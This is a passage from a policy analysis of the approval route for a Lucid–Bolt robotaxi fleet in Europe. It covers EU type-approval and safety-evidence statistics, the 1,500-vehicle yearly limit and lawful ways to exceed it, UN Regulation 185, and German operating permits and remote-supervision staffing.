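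The manufacturer collects all this in a simulation handbook. The authority reviews the handbook and may run physical tests to check the tools. Simulations from Nvidia or Bolt could be part of the evidence, but the manufacturer must explain why it trusts work done outside its organisation. Results from American streets would need particular care, because a simulator that proved accurate for wide roads in Arizona may not reproduce Madrid's motorcycles and narrow lanes.

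### One death in ten million hours

Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, using accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. The regulation sets no maximum number of deaths, but a footnote suggests an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. The footnote allows the manufacturer to use another measure if it can justify it.

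If each of Bolt's 25,000 cars drove for 10 hours a day, the fleet would run for 91 million hours a year. At the indicative rate, about nine people would die each year. The rate is not a quota, and the manufacturer would have to report every such crash without delay. According to the footnote, the rate is based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars together, so it is only a rough guide to the risk of a human-driven taxi in central Madrid, which would be the fairer comparison.

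The rate is also very hard to demonstrate. If a system caused deaths at exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours would be e^(−10⁻⁷ × T), which falls to 5% at about 30 million hours. A developer would therefore need about that many hours without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below the criterion. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours.

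| Fleet, at 10 hours a day | Hours per year | Time to reach 30 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 test cars | 365,000 | 82 years |
| 1,500 cars | 5.5 million | 5.5 years |
| 25,000 cars | 91 million | 4 months |

The full fleet could produce the evidence in four months, but it could not lawfully operate before the approval that the evidence was meant to support. The test would also reject good systems, because one that exactly met the criterion would have a 95% chance of at least one death during those 30 million hours. A system would need to be more than four times safer than the criterion requires to have an even chance of passing. After a major software update, it would also be unclear how many of the hours driven with the old version still counted.

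These numbers are the best reason to combine different kinds of evidence. Track tests show how the car handles known dangers, and simulation extends the results to many more versions of them. Driving on public roads can reveal situations that nobody thought to test. The audit checks whether the company would notice and fix a problem that the other methods missed. Less serious events, such as minor collisions and hard braking, happen far more often than deaths, so they can provide useful statistics much sooner. But their link to fatal crashes is uncertain, and a system could have few minor collisions and still fail badly in a rare situation.

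### Is this enough for software that learns from data?

Bolt plans to use trained models, whose decisions engineers cannot explain as they could explain hand-written rules. The Austrian transport agency AustriaTech (2026) raised this problem in its account of a workshop with city authorities, transport operators and researchers. It concluded that traditional tests are a poor way to audit AI systems. It considered measuring outcomes more promising, but noted that this is not yet a formal part of EU type-approval.

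The criticism is partly right, because the EU has no common outcome measure with a binding threshold. Many of the regulation's tests do measure outcomes, such as whether the car hits a dummy cyclist, and the manufacturer must compare the system's risk with that of human driving. A common threshold would make decisions more consistent, but if it concerned deaths, nobody could verify before launch that a system met it, for the reasons above.

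The authority's dependence on the applicant seems a more serious weakness. The manufacturer defines the ODD, proposes the criteria for acceptable risk, selects most of the scenarios and supplies nearly all of the data. Inspectors who see only samples may miss a gap in the argument, especially if they have little experience with such systems. Two national authorities could also reach different conclusions from the same file.

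The authority can counter this by adding scenarios, choosing the test conditions, inspecting confidential analysis and demanding more evidence. An applicant that it refuses cannot seek approval for the same type in another country. The Commission has also published guidance to make decisions more consistent, which government and industry experts helped to write, according to CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems*. Even with this guidance, the first authority to assess a large robotaxi programme will have to make many of these judgements without a precedent.

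### Who has received this approval

As of December 2026, no robotaxi is publicly known to hold an approval under Regulation 2022/1426. A company could have obtained one without announcing it, but the available evidence suggests otherwise. In May, AustriaTech reported that no automated bus had EU type-approval and called this the biggest obstacle to wider use. The same month, the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) found in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that manufacturers had not introduced Level 4 systems in Germany in significant numbers.

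Journalists and companies also use "approval" for test permits. *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany* (Huang, 2026) reports that KBA gave the Chinese company a permit in August to test Level 4 cars throughout Germany. Urban Transport Magazine's *HOLON and HOCHBAHN receive approval for autonomous driving* describes a similar permit for a driverless shuttle, which must carry a safety driver during the tests. Both permits fall under German law, and neither is an EU approval of the driving system.

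Volkswagen is one of the companies more likely to obtain an early approval. Its ID. Buzz AD is a self-driving electric van with a purpose-built sensor system, and Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026) reports that series production should begin in Hanover in 2027. If Volkswagen applies before Lucid, the authority handling its case will have decided how much evidence is enough. Lucid could benefit by choosing the same authority, though it would have no right to see Volkswagen's confidential file.

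## The EU limit of 1,500 vehicles a year, and lawful routes to a larger fleet

Even with both approvals, Lucid could put only 1,500 robotaxis of one type into service in the EU each year, and Bolt wants 25,000. The European Commission has said it will remove this limit, but so far has done so only for cars that park themselves.

### What the limit counts

Annex V to Regulation (EU) 2018/858 sets the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year. The limit applies to passenger cars approved as a "small series", a category with lighter requirements. Ordinary new cars have no yearly limit.

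The 1,500 limit is older than the EU's rules for approving driverless cars, which date from 2022. *Small Series and End-of-Series Limits* (2020), a British copy of the annex, already gives that figure for passenger cars. Small-series approval helps manufacturers, such as sports car makers, that sell too few vehicles to cover the cost of a full test programme. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) put driverless cars in the same category by adding requirements for complete driverless vehicles to the small-series part of the law, but not to the list for unlimited production. This scheme exempts driverless cars from some ordinary vehicle rules, and the European Commission treats the limit as a condition of those exemptions.

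The annex covers cars registered, supplied commercially or brought into use during the year. Lucid therefore could not deliver 3,000 cars in December and leave Bolt to register half of them in January. A slow first year would also be hard to make up later, because the limit applies to each year separately.

The limit of 1,500 a year covers all customers across the EU. If Lucid sold the same type to Uber for European cities, Uber's cars would count towards the same limit, leaving fewer for Bolt. Registrations in Great Britain do not count, since the annex covers only the Union and Britain has its own version. Cars registered in Northern Ireland may count, because EU approval rules still apply there, as the UK Government recognised in a memorandum on the driving-system regulation.

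### When two cars are different types

A second type would bring a second allowance of 1,500 vehicles. The manufacturer and body structure define a type, and the European Union also lists smaller differences that create only a "variant" or a "version" within a type.

| Difference between two cars | Does it create a new type? |
|---|---|
| Name, paint or trim | No |
| Motor power, maximum weight or number of seats | No, only a new version |
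| Two-wheel or four-wheel drive | No, only a new variant |
| A different body on the same floor and front structure | Yes, unless the manufacturer chooses to combine them |
| A different company as manufacturer of the finished car | Yes |
| Different sensors or driving software | Not on the listed criteria |

The last row is easy to misread because the driving-system rules define "type" more narrowly than the rules that set the 1,500 limit. Moving a sensor could require a new approval of the driving system, but it would not allow Lucid another 1,500 cars a year.

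Under these criteria, a robotaxi based on the Cosmos could be the same type as the Cosmos that families buy, because the two would probably share a body and a manufacturer. Every family Cosmos sold in the EU would then seem to count towards the 1,500. To avoid this, Lucid would have to persuade the approval authority to treat the robotaxi as a separate type. That may be possible, because the law requires cars of one type to share "at least" the listed features, which suggests that a manufacturer may define a type more narrowly.

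But if an authority accepted any definition of a vehicle type, however narrow, Lucid could get around the limit by dividing one robotaxi into three nominal types. A sensible authority would treat the robotaxi and the family car as separate types, since different technical requirements apply to them, but would refuse to separate two robotaxis that differ only in their seats.

### How many types the plan needs

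At 1,500 cars a year, one vehicle type would take 17 years to reach 25,000. The partners have published no delivery schedule, so the table is based on three assumptions: registrations start in January of the year shown, reach the limit every year and continue to the end of 2035, Bolt's target date for its wider fleet of 100,000 autonomous vehicles.

| First year | One type | Two types | Three types | Types needed for 25,000 |
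|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 36,000 | 3 |
| 2029 | 10,500 | 21,000 | 31,500 | 3 |
| 2030 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 | 3 |
| 2031 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 22,500 | 4 |

A 2028 start is optimistic, since neither the car nor its driving software is ready. Even with that start, two vehicle types would fall 1,000 cars short of the target. Any cars registered in Britain would be additional and could close that gap.

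The table also assumes that no car wears out. At ten hours a day and an average of 20 km/h, a robotaxi would cover 73,000 km a year. Replacement cars need registering too, so they use up the same allowance. The largest fleet that Bolt could maintain is therefore:

**1,500 × number of types × years each car stays in service**

If the cars lasted five years, one type could support a fleet of at most 7,500, and three types could support at most 22,500. With three types, each car would have to last a little over five and a half years to keep 25,000 on the road. The 17-year figure is too optimistic, because the first cars would almost certainly be scrapped before the last ones arrived.

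Bolt's wider target would need nine vehicle types in all, assuming deployment starts in 2028 and no vehicles are retired. This is less difficult than it sounds, because Bolt buys from several manufacturers. Lucid's quarter of the target is harder to meet because one company has to supply it.

### Several types from one manufacturer

The straightforward way to get more cars under current law is to approve more types. Lucid plans several models on the Midsize platform, and two SUVs with different bodies could each have their own allowance. If they shared a floor and front structure, Lucid could put them under one approval to save work, but it would then lose 1,500 cars a year. The larger Gravity could be a third type, although the partners have said the Bolt car will use the Midsize platform.

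Every additional type needs its own approvals, even if Lucid can reuse much of the evidence. Three robotaxi types are a lot for a company that has two models on sale and is short of money.

Multi-stage approval is another possible route. If Bolt or a software company completed Lucid's base car, the finished robotaxi would be a separate type because a different manufacturer would be responsible for it. In principle, Lucid could get approval for one robotaxi while Bolt completed another with the same body. But Bolt would have to actually take on the manufacturer's duties. Changing the legal form of a company's ownership does not require a new approval and would be a weak basis for claiming a new type.

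### National small series and individual approvals

A manufacturer can also ask one country for a national small-series approval. The limit for passenger cars is lower, at 250 per type a year, but it applies separately in each member state. Approvals in six countries would match the EU limit of 1,500. Approvals in thirteen would cover the 3,125 cars a year that Bolt needs on average to reach 25,000 in eight years.

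The scheme gives national authorities more freedom, because they may exempt a type from EU requirements if their country has set suitable alternative ones. The approval is at first valid only in that country, but Lucid could ask the authority to send copies to other countries. Each country then has two months to respond, and silence counts as acceptance. An authority may refuse only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the technical requirements behind the approval are not equivalent to its own.

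On paper, the 27 member states together could take 6,750 cars of one type each year, but this seems unlikely to work for robotaxis. A country with no rules for approving driverless cars has nothing to compare with another country's requirements, and could well argue that they are not equivalent. Lucid would also have to track a separate limit in every country, and Bolt could not move cars freely from a quiet market to a busy one. The scheme is better suited to a first few hundred cars in two or three countries that already cooperate.

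Individual approval has no comparable yearly limit. An authority examines one particular car, which need not be unique, and is not allowed to test it destructively. The owner can apply, so Bolt would not have to wait for Lucid. A national version again allows alternative requirements, and other countries must accept the result unless they have reasonable grounds to dispute that those requirements are equivalent or to believe that the car does not comply. Individual approval also covers type-approved cars that someone modifies before their first registration, which would fit an ordinary Lucid with a driving system added.

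For 25,000 cars over eight years, however, authorities would have to process more than 12 applications every working day. They might also object that a manufacturer building identical cars in series should apply for type-approval. Individual approval makes sense for a pilot fleet or for replacing a few damaged cars, but it would be a very slow way to build a European network.

### The exemption for new technology

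Lucid could request an exemption if an old rule blocked a car without a steering wheel, and the same exemption might also let it exceed 1,500 vehicles a year. It could not ask to be exempt from the limit itself, because the exemption covers only technical requirements. It would have to apply for an ordinary, unlimited approval and seek an exemption from each technical rule that the robotaxi could not meet.

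If the Commission authorised this, the approval would be valid for at least 36 months. The Commission could also set a maximum number of vehicles, so Lucid might still face a limit. If the Commission refused, any provisional national approval would end six months later. Cars built before then could still be registered in countries that had accepted the provisional approval, but Bolt could not order more.

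This is the only existing route that could give one robotaxi type an EU-wide approval for well over 1,500 cars a year, but it is also the least predictable. The Commission might question why driverless cars need an exemption for new technology when the EU already has a scheme for approving them. And if the Commission and enough member states were willing to let Lucid exceed 1,500, they could change the rule for every manufacturer instead. After granting an exemption, the Commission must start adapting the rules concerned anyway, and any restriction on numbers ends once it has done so.

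### National permits and later activation

Some countries issue their own permits for driverless vehicles, such as Germany's operating permit. These may allow cars that have no EU approval as driverless vehicles, but they are valid only in the country that issues them. Bolt could build a large fleet in one country this way, but it would need new permission in each additional country. Test permits are no substitute, because a taxi network of 25,000 cars could not count as a test programme.

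Lucid could sell any number of "ADS-ready" cars as ordinary, human-driven vehicles, but if it switched on the driving software after registration, it would need approval for the resulting driverless cars. EU approval now includes UN Regulation No 156 on software updates, under which a manufacturer cannot change approved characteristics of a registered car outside a controlled process. Turning an ordinary car into a driverless one would clearly change those characteristics.

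It is less clear whether cars activated in this way would count towards the 1,500, since they would already be registered and in use. If thousands of cars changed status at once, a regulator would probably see this as a way around the limit. Lucid should treat later activation as legally unsettled and not base its production plan on it.

### Parking first, robotaxis "by 2026"

The European Commission intended the limit to be temporary. When it adopted the driving-system rules in 2022, it planned to have requirements for unlimited production ready by July 2024, but it missed that date.

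In March 2025 Pierfrancesco Maran, a member of the European Parliament, asked when the restriction would end. Commission Executive Vice-President Stéphane Séjourné replied with a new timetable. The Commission planned to lift the limit for automated parking before the end of 2025, and for the other uses in the driving-system regulation, including robotaxis in a predefined area, "by 2026" (Maran and Séjourné, 2025, *Supporting autonomous vehicles and innovation in the EU automotive sector*).

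The EU lifted the limit for automated parking a few months late, and doing so took two acts. Regulation 2026/481 set the technical requirements in March. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reported that this regulation had removed the restriction on numbers. But manufacturers could not get an unlimited approval until the European Commission added automated parking to the list of systems for unlimited production through Regulation 2026/1188, which took effect on 22 June.

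The Commission had practical reasons to lift the limit for parking systems first. Suppliers already had systems ready for mass production, and these work only in parking areas, at no more than 30 km/h. The cars also have manual controls, and newer versions of the UN steering and braking rules cover such dual-mode vehicles. In return for unlimited numbers, the collision rules are stricter than those for city driving. A parking system must avoid hitting anyone who cuts in or crosses its path, whereas a robotaxi only has to reduce the force of some impacts.

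| Step towards unlimited numbers | Automated parking | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical rules for the driving system | In force | In force for small series |
| Place on the list for unlimited production | In force since 22 June 2026 | No act or draft published |
| Yearly limit per passenger-car type | None | 1,500 |

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft extending the change to robotaxis. Its "automotive omnibus", a package of proposals to simplify vehicle law, seems to deal with other matters. A Council of the European Union staff document lists two topics under Regulation 2018/858: a new category for small cars, and connections between electric cars and the power grid.

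The Commission could still adopt an act before the year ends. The second parking act took three months from adoption to entry into force, so on the same schedule an act adopted in late December would apply from about the end of March 2027. That would be early enough for Lucid, whose robotaxi will not be ready before then. A delay until 2029 or 2030 would matter much more, because Lucid has to decide well in advance how many types to develop.

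### UN Regulation 185

The Commission has linked its timetable to work at the United Nations. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum where governments agree common vehicle rules, and on 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation with the same requirements falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The United States, China and Canada take part only in the 1998 agreement, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report. Lucid therefore could not bring an American approval to Europe under Regulation 185.

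The UN regulation has a wider scope than the EU's driving-system rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light vehicles among the vehicles covered. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes use on roads ranging from motorways to complex city streets. The regulation could therefore cover a car that drives across a whole country, which the EU's three permitted uses exclude.

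The manufacturer must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Suppose Lucid claims that its car can turn right without putting cyclists at unreasonable risk. Lucid would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the sensors detect a cyclist alongside, that the software predicts the cyclist's path, and that the car gives way in time. Each claim needs evidence from simulation, track tests or real traffic. Lucid would also have to look for conditions that could make a claim false, such as rain on a camera or a bus hiding the cyclist. If the evidence for detection came only from dry weather, an assessor could reject the argument even if every test car had turned safely.

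EU rules already require a similar argument, but combine it with fixed scenarios and numerical thresholds. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the UN rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail criteria. This suits software that may meet situations no test designer thought of. It also leaves more to each authority's judgement, so two authorities could more easily disagree about the same car.

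UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the required standard as performing at least as well as a competent human driver. That could be stricter than the EU's comparison with human-driven vehicles in a similar service, because accident statistics include tired, drunk and distracted drivers.

Some details are still open. In May, experts considered a proposal to include animals in the definition of other road users. Some asked whether a system would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

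Regulation 185 is not yet in force, but it should take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, giving them six months to object. More than one-fifth of the agreement's 62 parties, or at least 13, would have to object to stop it, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. François Guichard, secretary of the responsible UNECE working party, also told AFP to expect January 2027. UN News had incorrectly reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month.

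### Why the UN regulation does not lift the limit

The January date will not change how many robotaxis Lucid can register in the EU, because Regulation 185 covers the driving system and the limit applies to the complete car. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that UN regulations enter EU type-approval either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation. For robotaxis, the Commission would have to decide whether Regulation 185 should be a requirement or an alternative, and how it should fit with the EU's own driving-system rules. It would also have to add robotaxis to the list for unlimited production, as it did for parking.

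Until then, a car with a driving system approved under Regulation 185 could still be subject to the limit. Mutual recognition would not change this. If Japan approved the system, other parties applying the regulation would accept its certificate for the system, but the finished car would still need EU approval.

The June vote did weaken one reason for the limit. The forum also amended about 90 existing UN regulations so that they can apply to automated vehicles, including those without manual controls. The small-series scheme exempts driverless cars from rules written for human drivers, and they will need fewer exemptions once the amendments apply. If a robotaxi can meet all the vehicle rules, it is harder to justify keeping it in a category meant for cars that cannot.

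### Should the limit stay?

Those who want to remove the limit argue mainly that Europe is falling behind. In the question, Maran cites a forecast that autonomous vehicles will add €400 billion of value to the global car industry by 2035, and complains that the United States and China have moved ahead. Robotaxi fleets in those two countries more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted by AFP. Under the limit, Europe would need at least six approved types to build a comparable fleet in one year.

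Building fewer cars also makes each one more expensive. Suppose that developing and approving one type cost €120 million, an invented figure. That would add €80,000 to the cost of each car if Lucid built 1,500, €10,000 if it built 12,000 over eight years, and €4,800 if it built all 25,000. Developing three types to escape the limit would add costs without making the driving software safer.

In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the engineer Siddartha Khastgir says that fragmented approaches have caused developers confusion and extra work. Common rules address this problem, but the EU limit could undo part of the benefit if a car that meets the global rules still has to follow a special European production plan.

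The case for keeping the limit is that a fault in driving software can be present in every car at once, whereas a careless taxi driver endangers only the people near one car. Suppose an approved system caused one death per million hours, ten times the EU's indicative rate, and nobody had noticed before launch. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would cause five or six deaths a year, and a fleet of 25,000 would cause about 91. A smaller fleet gives authorities time to find the fault before it does as much harm.

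No robotaxi is publicly known to have passed the EU driving-system approval, which is another reason for caution. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the UN rules but urges restraint. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

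The safety argument is persuasive for the first few years, but a limit per vehicle type is a poor way to act on it. Five types would allow 7,500 new cars a year, which could all run the same software and share any fault in it. Two small manufacturers with independent systems would each face the same limit as a company whose software was in every car. A limit on the number of cars using one driving system would address the risk more directly.

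It would also make sense for the limit to rise with experience. If Lucid registered 1,500 cars of one type evenly through each year, and each drove ten hours a day, the fleet would complete 30 million hours in about three years and four months. That is roughly how much driving without a death is needed to support the EU's indicative rate. By then Bolt would have about 5,000 of these cars. If their record was good, keeping the limit at 1,500 would protect few people and hold back a system with better evidence of safety than any newcomer. The authority should respond to a poor record by restricting the existing fleet, whatever the number of new registrations.

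Removing the limit would not by itself give Bolt 25,000 working robotaxis. In his reply to Maran, Séjourné also named national traffic rules and obstacles to cross-border services as barriers to deploying large numbers of vehicles.

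## Germany: vehicle permit, approved area and remote supervision

Germany is one of the two markets Bolt wants to enter after Madrid. Its parliament legalised Level 4 driving in 2021 by adding sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance known as the AFGBV, sets out the procedures. Both laws are in force, and the rules below include the ordinance's latest amendment, of 12 May 2026.

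A driverless car needs three decisions before it can enter regular service:

| Step | Who applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operating permit for the vehicle | Manufacturer | The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) |
| Approval of the operating area | Keeper | The authority named by state law, and the federal motorway company for motorways |
| Registration | Keeper | The local registration office |

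The "keeper" is the person or company that runs the car, which would be Bolt if it owned and operated the fleet. The steps must happen in order, because Bolt must submit the operating permit when it applies for an area, and the registration office needs both the permit and the area approval. A delay at KBA would therefore delay every later step. Bolt would also need a passenger-transport licence to charge for rides.

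### The operating permit

If Lucid applied as manufacturer, it would have to declare that the car meets the technical requirements and will continue to do so as its parts age. It would submit an operating manual, a functional description, safety and cybersecurity concepts, and a catalogue of test scenarios. It would also need evidence that the car can handle conditions that may occur in its operating area but nobody can reproduce in a test.

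KBA either examines the file itself or appoints a technical service or another expert body to do so. The federal cybersecurity office takes part in the security review, and the manufacturer must lend KBA a car for this review free of charge. Testers must drive in real traffic, and they also use simulations and track tests. They must check every relevant requirement at least in simulation, and run each dangerous scenario from the manufacturer's analysis with at least three combinations of values, such as speed and distance.

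The German rules use the same cut-in formula as the EU's driving-system regulation, but several other requirements are stricter:

| Requirement | German ordinance | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety | Safer than vehicles driven by people | No more risk than comparable human-driven vehicles |
| Crossing pedestrian the car must avoid | Up to 7 km/h | Up to 5 km/h |
| Crossing cyclist the car must avoid | Up to 25 km/h | Up to 15 km/h |
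| Pulling out in front of traffic with priority | The other vehicle must stay more than 3 seconds from the collision point | In heavy traffic, the other driver must have at least 1.5 seconds to react |
| Steering the car from outside at low speed | From within 6 metres | From within 10 metres |

At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about 42 metres in three seconds. A robotaxi turning left in Munich would have to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic longer than that, even where an experienced taxi driver might go. The manufacturer may depart from some of these values if it documents a sufficient safety case, but a German application could still be incomplete if its evidence was prepared only for the EU tests.

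The KBA grants the permit if the file is complete, the car meets the requirements, and its operation neither disrupts traffic nor endangers people. It can add conditions at any time. It must revoke the permit if the manufacturer gave false information or withheld important data, or if someone modified the car without permission so that it no longer complies.

KBA must also revoke the permit on a much broader ground, which applies if it "cannot rule out" a danger to life or limb. Nobody can rule that out for any car, so KBA will presumably apply the clause only to specific, serious dangers. Legislators would do better to use the test for operating areas, which compares the risk with that of ordinary local traffic.

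The AFGBV sets neither a deadline for KBA's decision nor a fee. Under general administrative law, an applicant can sue if the authority has not decided after three months, but the court must give the authority more time if it has a good reason, and a complex safety file could well be one. The German government's 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, estimated that KBA would collect about €900,000 in additional fees, but this does not show what one application would cost.

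### How the permit relates to EU approval

The German ordinance sets no limit on the number of vehicles. The KBA can issue a general permit for cars built in series, and the state authority can approve an area for many identical cars at once. However, EU vehicle-approval law still applies under the ordinance, so Lucid would still need an approval for the car itself.

This suggests a possible way around the EU limit of 1,500 cars a year. Lucid could get ordinary EU approval, which has no cap on numbers, for a dual-mode car as a human-driven vehicle, and then get a German permit for its driving system. Bolt could then register more than 1,500 of these cars a year, but could run them without drivers only in Germany. This route would not suit a car without a steering wheel, which would have difficulty getting the ordinary EU approval.

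It is uncertain whether KBA would accept this. Germany intended its national rules to fill the gap until the EU had its own, and the EU has had rules for driverless passenger cars since 2022. A study by U. Steininger for the regional mobility network innocam.NRW, summarised by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists where German law still goes further than the EU regulation: vehicle classes that the regulation does not cover, approval of operating areas, testing, and later activation of driving functions. The list does not include a separate national permit for an ordinary passenger car. Lucid should therefore ask KBA for a written answer before planning a larger German fleet around this route.

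If Lucid instead obtained EU approval of the driving system, Bolt would still need approval for its German operating area. The ordinance predates the EU regulation by six weeks and does not specify how an EU certificate fits into the German procedure. It does allow KBA to recognise an operating permit from another EU or EEA country, at the keeper's request, if that country applied equivalent safety standards and the permit describes the kind of area in which the car can drive itself. Since Germany has to recognise EU approvals, KBA should not repeat the technical examination, but Bolt would need to settle this with KBA and the state authority before applying.

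Germany also has a procedure for switching on driving functions after a car has been registered, which could matter for an "ADS-ready" Lucid. The keeper needs KBA's approval to activate them, and KBA decides which technical requirements apply. This gives later activation a clearer legal basis than the EU rules do, but it does not settle whether such cars would count towards the EU limit.

### Approval of the operating area

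Bolt would choose the area and submit a digital map of the roads and a description of the service. It would have to show that a supervisor can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres anywhere in the area at any time, so it would need to check the mobile network street by street and leave out places with poor coverage. The application also includes the operating permit, a declaration that Bolt has the necessary staff and equipment, and criminal-record and driving-licence checks for the people responsible.

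The authority approves the area if:

- the car can handle it, according to the operating permit
- the roads meet the car's technical requirements
- the service does not disrupt traffic or put people at significantly more risk than ordinary local traffic does
- no other public interest, such as protection from noise and pollution, stands in the way

The last condition leaves the authority some discretion because the ordinance gives only one example of a public interest. The authority can also require Bolt to pay for an expert report. It must consult the municipality concerned but does not need its consent, so a city can block the service only if it is the approving authority. As with the vehicle permit, the decision has no deadline.

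A large operating area may need approval from more than one authority. If Bolt wanted to serve Munich and its airport by motorway, it would need approval from both the Bavarian authority and the federal motorway company. A service covering Hamburg and suburbs in Schleswig-Holstein would need approval from both states. Each authority must consult the other before deciding, but either could refuse approval for its own part of the area.

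The authority can suspend Bolt's approval for an area if, for example, roadworks mean that a street no longer meets the car's requirements and Bolt cannot show that the service is still safe there. It must revoke the approval if a car drives itself outside the area. If one approval covered 1,000 cars, this wording could mean that one car's mistake ends the approval for all of them. A sensible authority would distinguish a map error that Bolt quickly corrected from deliberate use outside the area, but Bolt should ask for conditions that state this distinction.

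The states have discretion in approving operating areas, and differences between them were a concern from the start. According to a Bundestag paper, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, objected in 2021 to having a different authority approve areas in each state and wanted the KBA to do it instead. The legislature left approval with the state authorities. In 2024 the transport ministry published assessment guidelines to make their decisions more consistent, but these are only recommendations.

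### Registration

To register a car, Bolt needs the operating permit, the area approval and liability insurance. The registration certificate records both permissions and restricts use of the driving system to the approved area.

Bolt therefore could not register cars for driverless use in Germany before a city was ready for them. If an area approval ends, the keeper must immediately take the affected cars out of service. To move 100 cars from Munich to Hamburg, Bolt would need changes to their registration documents and a Hamburg area approval that covered them.

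### What the manufacturer and keeper must do

Lucid would have to supply repair information, maintain the safety documentation and give Bolt a copy of the operating manual. It would also have to train Bolt's maintenance staff and supervisors, because the ordinance requires them to complete a course run by the manufacturer. The training could take substantial work if Nvidia wrote the software, since Lucid's trainers would need to explain how it behaves. Any later change to the vehicle needs KBA's approval before use.

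As keeper, Bolt would have to check each car every day before it starts operating. The check starts with a short drive to activate the systems, then covers the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and other safety equipment. Each car also needs a full inspection every 90 days and an official roadworthiness test every six months. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need about 11 full inspections a day and 2,000 official tests a year.

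The ordinance requires the staff to be master car mechanics, or engineers or state-certified technicians with at least three years' experience in the automotive sector. Read literally, this applies even to the daily checks. If each check took 15 minutes, 1,000 cars would need 250 hours of qualified work a day. If each employee worked 1,600 hours a year, Bolt would need about 57 people for these checks alone.

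### Technical supervision

German law requires a human who can intervene remotely in a Level 4 car, though that person does not have to watch it constantly. This person, called the technical supervision, can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes, but does not steer it. For example, if a delivery van blocks the street, the robotaxi stops and might propose crossing a solid line to pass it. The supervisor examines the data and decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The car must still check the traffic itself and must not carry out the manoeuvre if it would endanger anyone.

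After such a stop, the supervisor must establish why the car stopped and whether it needed to, and document the result before letting it continue. If a technical defect caused the stop, a person has to drive the car manually until the defect is fixed. Bolt would therefore need mobile teams near the cars as well as a control room. A car that endangers or obstructs traffic must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor can then examine the recorded data.

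A supervisor needs:

- a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training from the manufacturer
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle
- a clean enough record, with no more than three penalty points

With the keeper's consent, a supervisor can use assistants who have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the automotive sector. They must repeat the manufacturer's training at least once a year and pass a practical test with simulated faults. Those who release manoeuvres also need a driving licence. Assistants do not need an engineering qualification, so Bolt could staff most of its control room with experienced dispatchers or drivers, led by a smaller number of engineers.

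One person may supervise several cars. The law sets no fixed ratio, but Bolt must at all times be able to switch off every car and approve its manoeuvres. The practical limit depends on how often the cars need help.

### A staffing example for 1,000 cars

Suppose Bolt runs 1,000 cars for ten hours a day and each employee works 1,600 hours a year, after holidays, illness and training. The table compares one supervisor for every 10 cars with one for every 50. Both ratios are assumptions, as is the annual cost of €70,000 per employee.

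| | 1 to 10 | 1 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors on duty with all cars on the road | 100 | 20 |
| Hours of supervision a year | 365,000 | 73,000 |
| Employees needed | 228 | 46 |
| Cost per car a year | €16,000 | €3,200 |

The same fleet would need about 2,280 human drivers, so even the lower ratio would cut driving labour by nine-tenths. At the higher ratio, Bolt would need more people for the daily vehicle checks than for remote supervision. Neither figure includes the mobile teams.

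Whether one person can supervise 50 cars depends on how often the software needs help. If each car needed help once every two hours and each case took three minutes, a supervisor with 10 cars would be busy for a quarter of the time. One with 50 cars would have 75 minutes of work in every hour. Each car would have to need help about a fifth as often for the two supervisors to have the same workload.

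Bolt would also have to plan for many cars stopping at once. If a power cut disabled traffic lights and 100 cars requested help, 100 supervisors could respond to all of them immediately. With only 20 supervisors, the last passengers would wait 12 minutes before anyone began to deal with their car. An authority should ask for the expected rate of requests and a plan for peaks in demand, because an average ratio of cars to supervisors would not reveal this problem.

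### Testing permits

Most German projects described as robotaxis still operate under a testing permit. The vehicle's keeper applies to KBA, which took over handling these applications from the states, according to KBA's *Testing approval*.

| | Testing permit | Regular service |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | An already approved car that someone has since modified | A vehicle with an operating permit |
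| Main evidence | A development concept and competent, reliable staff | A full safety file and tests |
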